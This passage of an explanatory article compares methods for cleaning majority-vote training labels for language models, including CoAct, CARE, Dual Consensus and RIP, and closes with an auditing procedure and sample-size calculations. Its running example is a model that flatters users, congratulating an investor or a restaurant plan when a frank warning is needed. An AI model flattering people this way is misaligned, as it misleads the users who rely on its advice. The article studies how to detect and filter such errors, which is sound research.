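The comparison methods bought the same number of labels, either at random or where the model seemed uncertain. After four rounds, accuracy was:

| Model and test | Before training | Best comparison method | CoAct |
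|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, GSM8K | 23.5% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3 8B, MATH | 4.6% | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 88.4% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 69.2% | 70.9% | 75.7% |

CoAct's lead came from its extra training data, not from its choice of what to label. When Llama-3 8B trained only on the labels CoAct requested, it scored 36.4% on GSM8K, below the best comparison method. Adding the model's own labels raised this to 41.2%, and adding the new problems as well raised it to 43.6%. With these additions, CoAct's training sets were about three times the size of its label budget. On MATH, where Llama-3 8B began at under 5%, CoAct did worse than random selection in the first round, probably because the votes were so often wrong.

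Checking high-consistency examples found errors. In the fourth round on GSM8K, 83% of the pairs that CoAct picked as unusual had the wrong label, compared with 70% of those it picked for having the lowest vote shares above the threshold. The best thresholds were again around four or five votes out of eight.

Xu and colleagues also calculate that if a share ε of unchecked labels is wrong at random, n of them carry at most as much information as n(1 − 2ε)² correct labels. At an error rate of 20%, 700 unchecked labels are worth at most 252 correct ones, and at 40%, at most 28. The formula assumes random errors, so it overstates the value of labels that are all biased towards flattery.

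### Buying labels where the vote misleads most

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning with majority votes. Their method, CARE, obtains correct answers for 20% of the training problems. A small classifier first estimates how likely each vote is to be right from the spread of answers, the response lengths and the model's internal activations. CARE keeps the votes with the highest estimates and weights them accordingly. For the rest, it predicts how much a correct answer would change the training signal, gets answers where the change would be largest, and drops the remainder.

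The change is the distance between two lists of advantages, one calculated from the vote and the other from the correct label. On the restaurant prompt, the vote would give each of the seven congratulations an advantage of 0.38 and the warning −2.65. A human label in favour of the warning would reverse every sign, making the distance 2√8, or about 5.7, the largest possible with eight samples. But if all eight replies congratulated the user, every advantage would be zero whichever label was used. Buying a human label would then change nothing, and a written demonstration would be more useful.

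The average scores on six mathematics tests were:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, with a random 20% replaced by correct labels | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, with 20% correct labels | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Correct labels for everything | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Replacing a random fifth of the labels barely helped when the wrong votes stayed in the other four fifths. CARE closed between 55% and 88% of the gap to full labelling. It also beat a version that used the answer key to pick the most valuable labels but kept all the other votes, which scored 35.0% with the 4-billion-parameter model. Removing doubtful votes therefore seems to matter as much as obtaining labels. In a separate test, masking the wrong votes prevented the collapse that otherwise followed a steady fall in vote accuracy.

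These studies used problems with definite answers. Labeling conduct costs more, and on a question such as the dying father's prognosis, a second label that differs from the first may reflect a disagreement rather than an error.

### A second vote from the same model

Another approach is to look for wrong majorities without labels. In *Dual Consensus*, Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) have the model write 16 responses, train a temporary copy for one step to make those responses less likely, and have the copy write 16 more. The label is the answer whose vote shares in the two sets, a and b, have the highest harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b).

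Suppose a wrong answer gets 60% of the first vote but only 10% of the second, while the right answer gets 30% and then 40%. The wrong answer scores 0.17 and the right answer scores 0.34, so the right answer wins despite losing the first vote.

Across eight tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 50.9% with the full method, 50.2% with ordinary majority voting and 53.5% with correct labels. A smaller Llama model scored 31.4% with the full method and 27.8% with ordinary voting. But the second vote may contribute little. When Du and colleagues replaced it with a plain vote and kept the rest of the method, Qwen3-8B's average on five tests fell only from 56.3% to 56.0%.

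The method can't detect an error that wins both votes, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Their proof that it finds the right answer assumes that the temporary training step weakens the wrong answer much more than the right one. But the step discourages whatever the model tends to write, whether right or wrong. A model that habitually flatters people would probably still congratulate the investor after this step, just in different words.

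### Filtering whole prompts

A developer can also drop a prompt because the responses to it vary widely in quality. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) do this in *R.I.P* with a method called Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP). They assume that unclear prompts produce some poor responses and a wide range of quality. For each prompt, the model writes 64 responses, and a reward model picks the best and worst as a preference pair. RIP keeps the prompt only if the worst response is relatively long and has a relatively high reward, and the reward gap between the two is small.

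RIP kept 4,538 of 20,000 real user prompts. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 57.8% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general requests, when trained on these prompts, compared with 48.4% when trained on all 20,000. RIP also beat unfiltered sets of the same size, so the gain didn't come from using less data. On human-rated pairs, filtering also raised the win rate from 25.2% to 34.6%.

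But RIP also removed every unsafe prompt. Before filtering, GPT-4 had refused 12.3% of the prompts at least once in three attempts. After filtering, that share was 0.0%. Refusals tend to be short and to get low rewards, so the filter rejected these prompts as low quality. Yu and colleagues count this as a benefit, but a developer who wants to teach refusals would lose about 2,450 prompts, and the main tests would not detect the loss. Yu and colleagues recommend safety evaluations as future work.

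RIP could discard the restaurant prompt in the same way. If the reward model scores frank replies highly, the one warning will score far above the worst congratulation, and RIP treats a large gap as a sign of a bad prompt. But a preference pair needs a wide gap between the good reply and the bad one for a model to learn the difference.

### A procedure for choosing and testing a filter

No study has tested the following procedure as a whole. Some steps have experimental support, and others are inferences from the results.

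1. **Score each category separately.** The loss of every unsafe prompt under RIP shows how much an overall average can hide. Splitting the scores by topic, language and kind of response is an inference from that result.

2. **Set thresholds on a small checked sample.** Prasad and colleagues chose their settings this way, and the best threshold in CoAct varied between datasets. Choosing a separate threshold for each category is an inference, and rare categories may have too few checked examples to support one.

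3. **Reserve places for rare categories.** *VeriGraph* combines a pass-rate band with quotas for each data source, though it uses them to favour longer tasks. CReST's results on images support keeping more from small classes. Quotas for emergencies or refusals are an inference, and people should check the examples that fill them, since a quota also lets in mistakes.

4. **Send rejected examples for checking, and leave unchecked votes out.** CARE's results support this for labels that come from voting. Human-written demonstrations already have an external source, so it seems better to keep them until a second person finds a fault, but that is an inference.

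5. **Audit highly consistent examples.** CoAct found many errors by picking unusual examples above the threshold. A developer also needs a random sample, because deliberately picking suspicious examples finds errors without showing how common they are.

6. **Keep the filtering model fixed.** This prevents a model from changing the votes that it then trains on, the feedback behind the worst cases of sharpening. It is an inference that a frozen filter would be safer for conduct, and even fixed votes can ruin a model in long training. Scores based on an answer key are different. Bae and colleagues got 29.8% by measuring pass rates during training and 26.3% by measuring them once with the starting model. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) also found that old pass rates let through many problems that had become too easy.

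7. **Compare the result with a random subset of equal size.** Guha and colleagues found that random selection beat a majority filter in mathematics and science, while RIP beat unfiltered data at every size tested. Without this comparison, a developer can't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of having less data.

### What an audit can establish

Suppose people check 300 highly consistent examples, drawn at random, and find no errors. If the true error rate were e, the chance of this result would be (1 − e)^300. Setting that equal to 5% gives

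```
e = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%
```

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. With one error in 300, this upper limit would rise to about 1.6%.

The same calculation for a category with 20 checked examples gives a limit of about 14%. Even if all 20 checked gas warnings were correct, one in eight gas warnings in the full dataset could still be wrong. To show that the error rate is below 1% in each of ten categories, people would have to check about 3,000 examples. A category that makes up 0.5% of the data has a 22% chance of not appearing in the overall sample of 300, so every example in it could be wrong without the check finding any of them.

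If checkers miss half the errors, 300 clean results only show that the error rate is below about 2%. For conduct, checkers should also judge the response before seeing how consistently the model gave it, because a unanimous vote might influence them.

### Making the comparison fair

For the final comparison, the developer trains one model on the filtered data, one on a random subset of the same size, and one on the full dataset. The first two get the same number of training steps. A fourth model, trained on a random subset with the same mix of categories as the filtered data, would also be useful. If it does as well as the filtered model, the improvement came from the change in mix, and the developer could get it without any resampling.

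Each model then needs a separate score for every category that matters. With 200 test messages about gas leaks and accuracy near 50%, a difference of less than about ten points between two models could easily be chance. The gas company would need about 800 such messages to halve that margin, and would have to repeat the training to see how much the results vary between runs.
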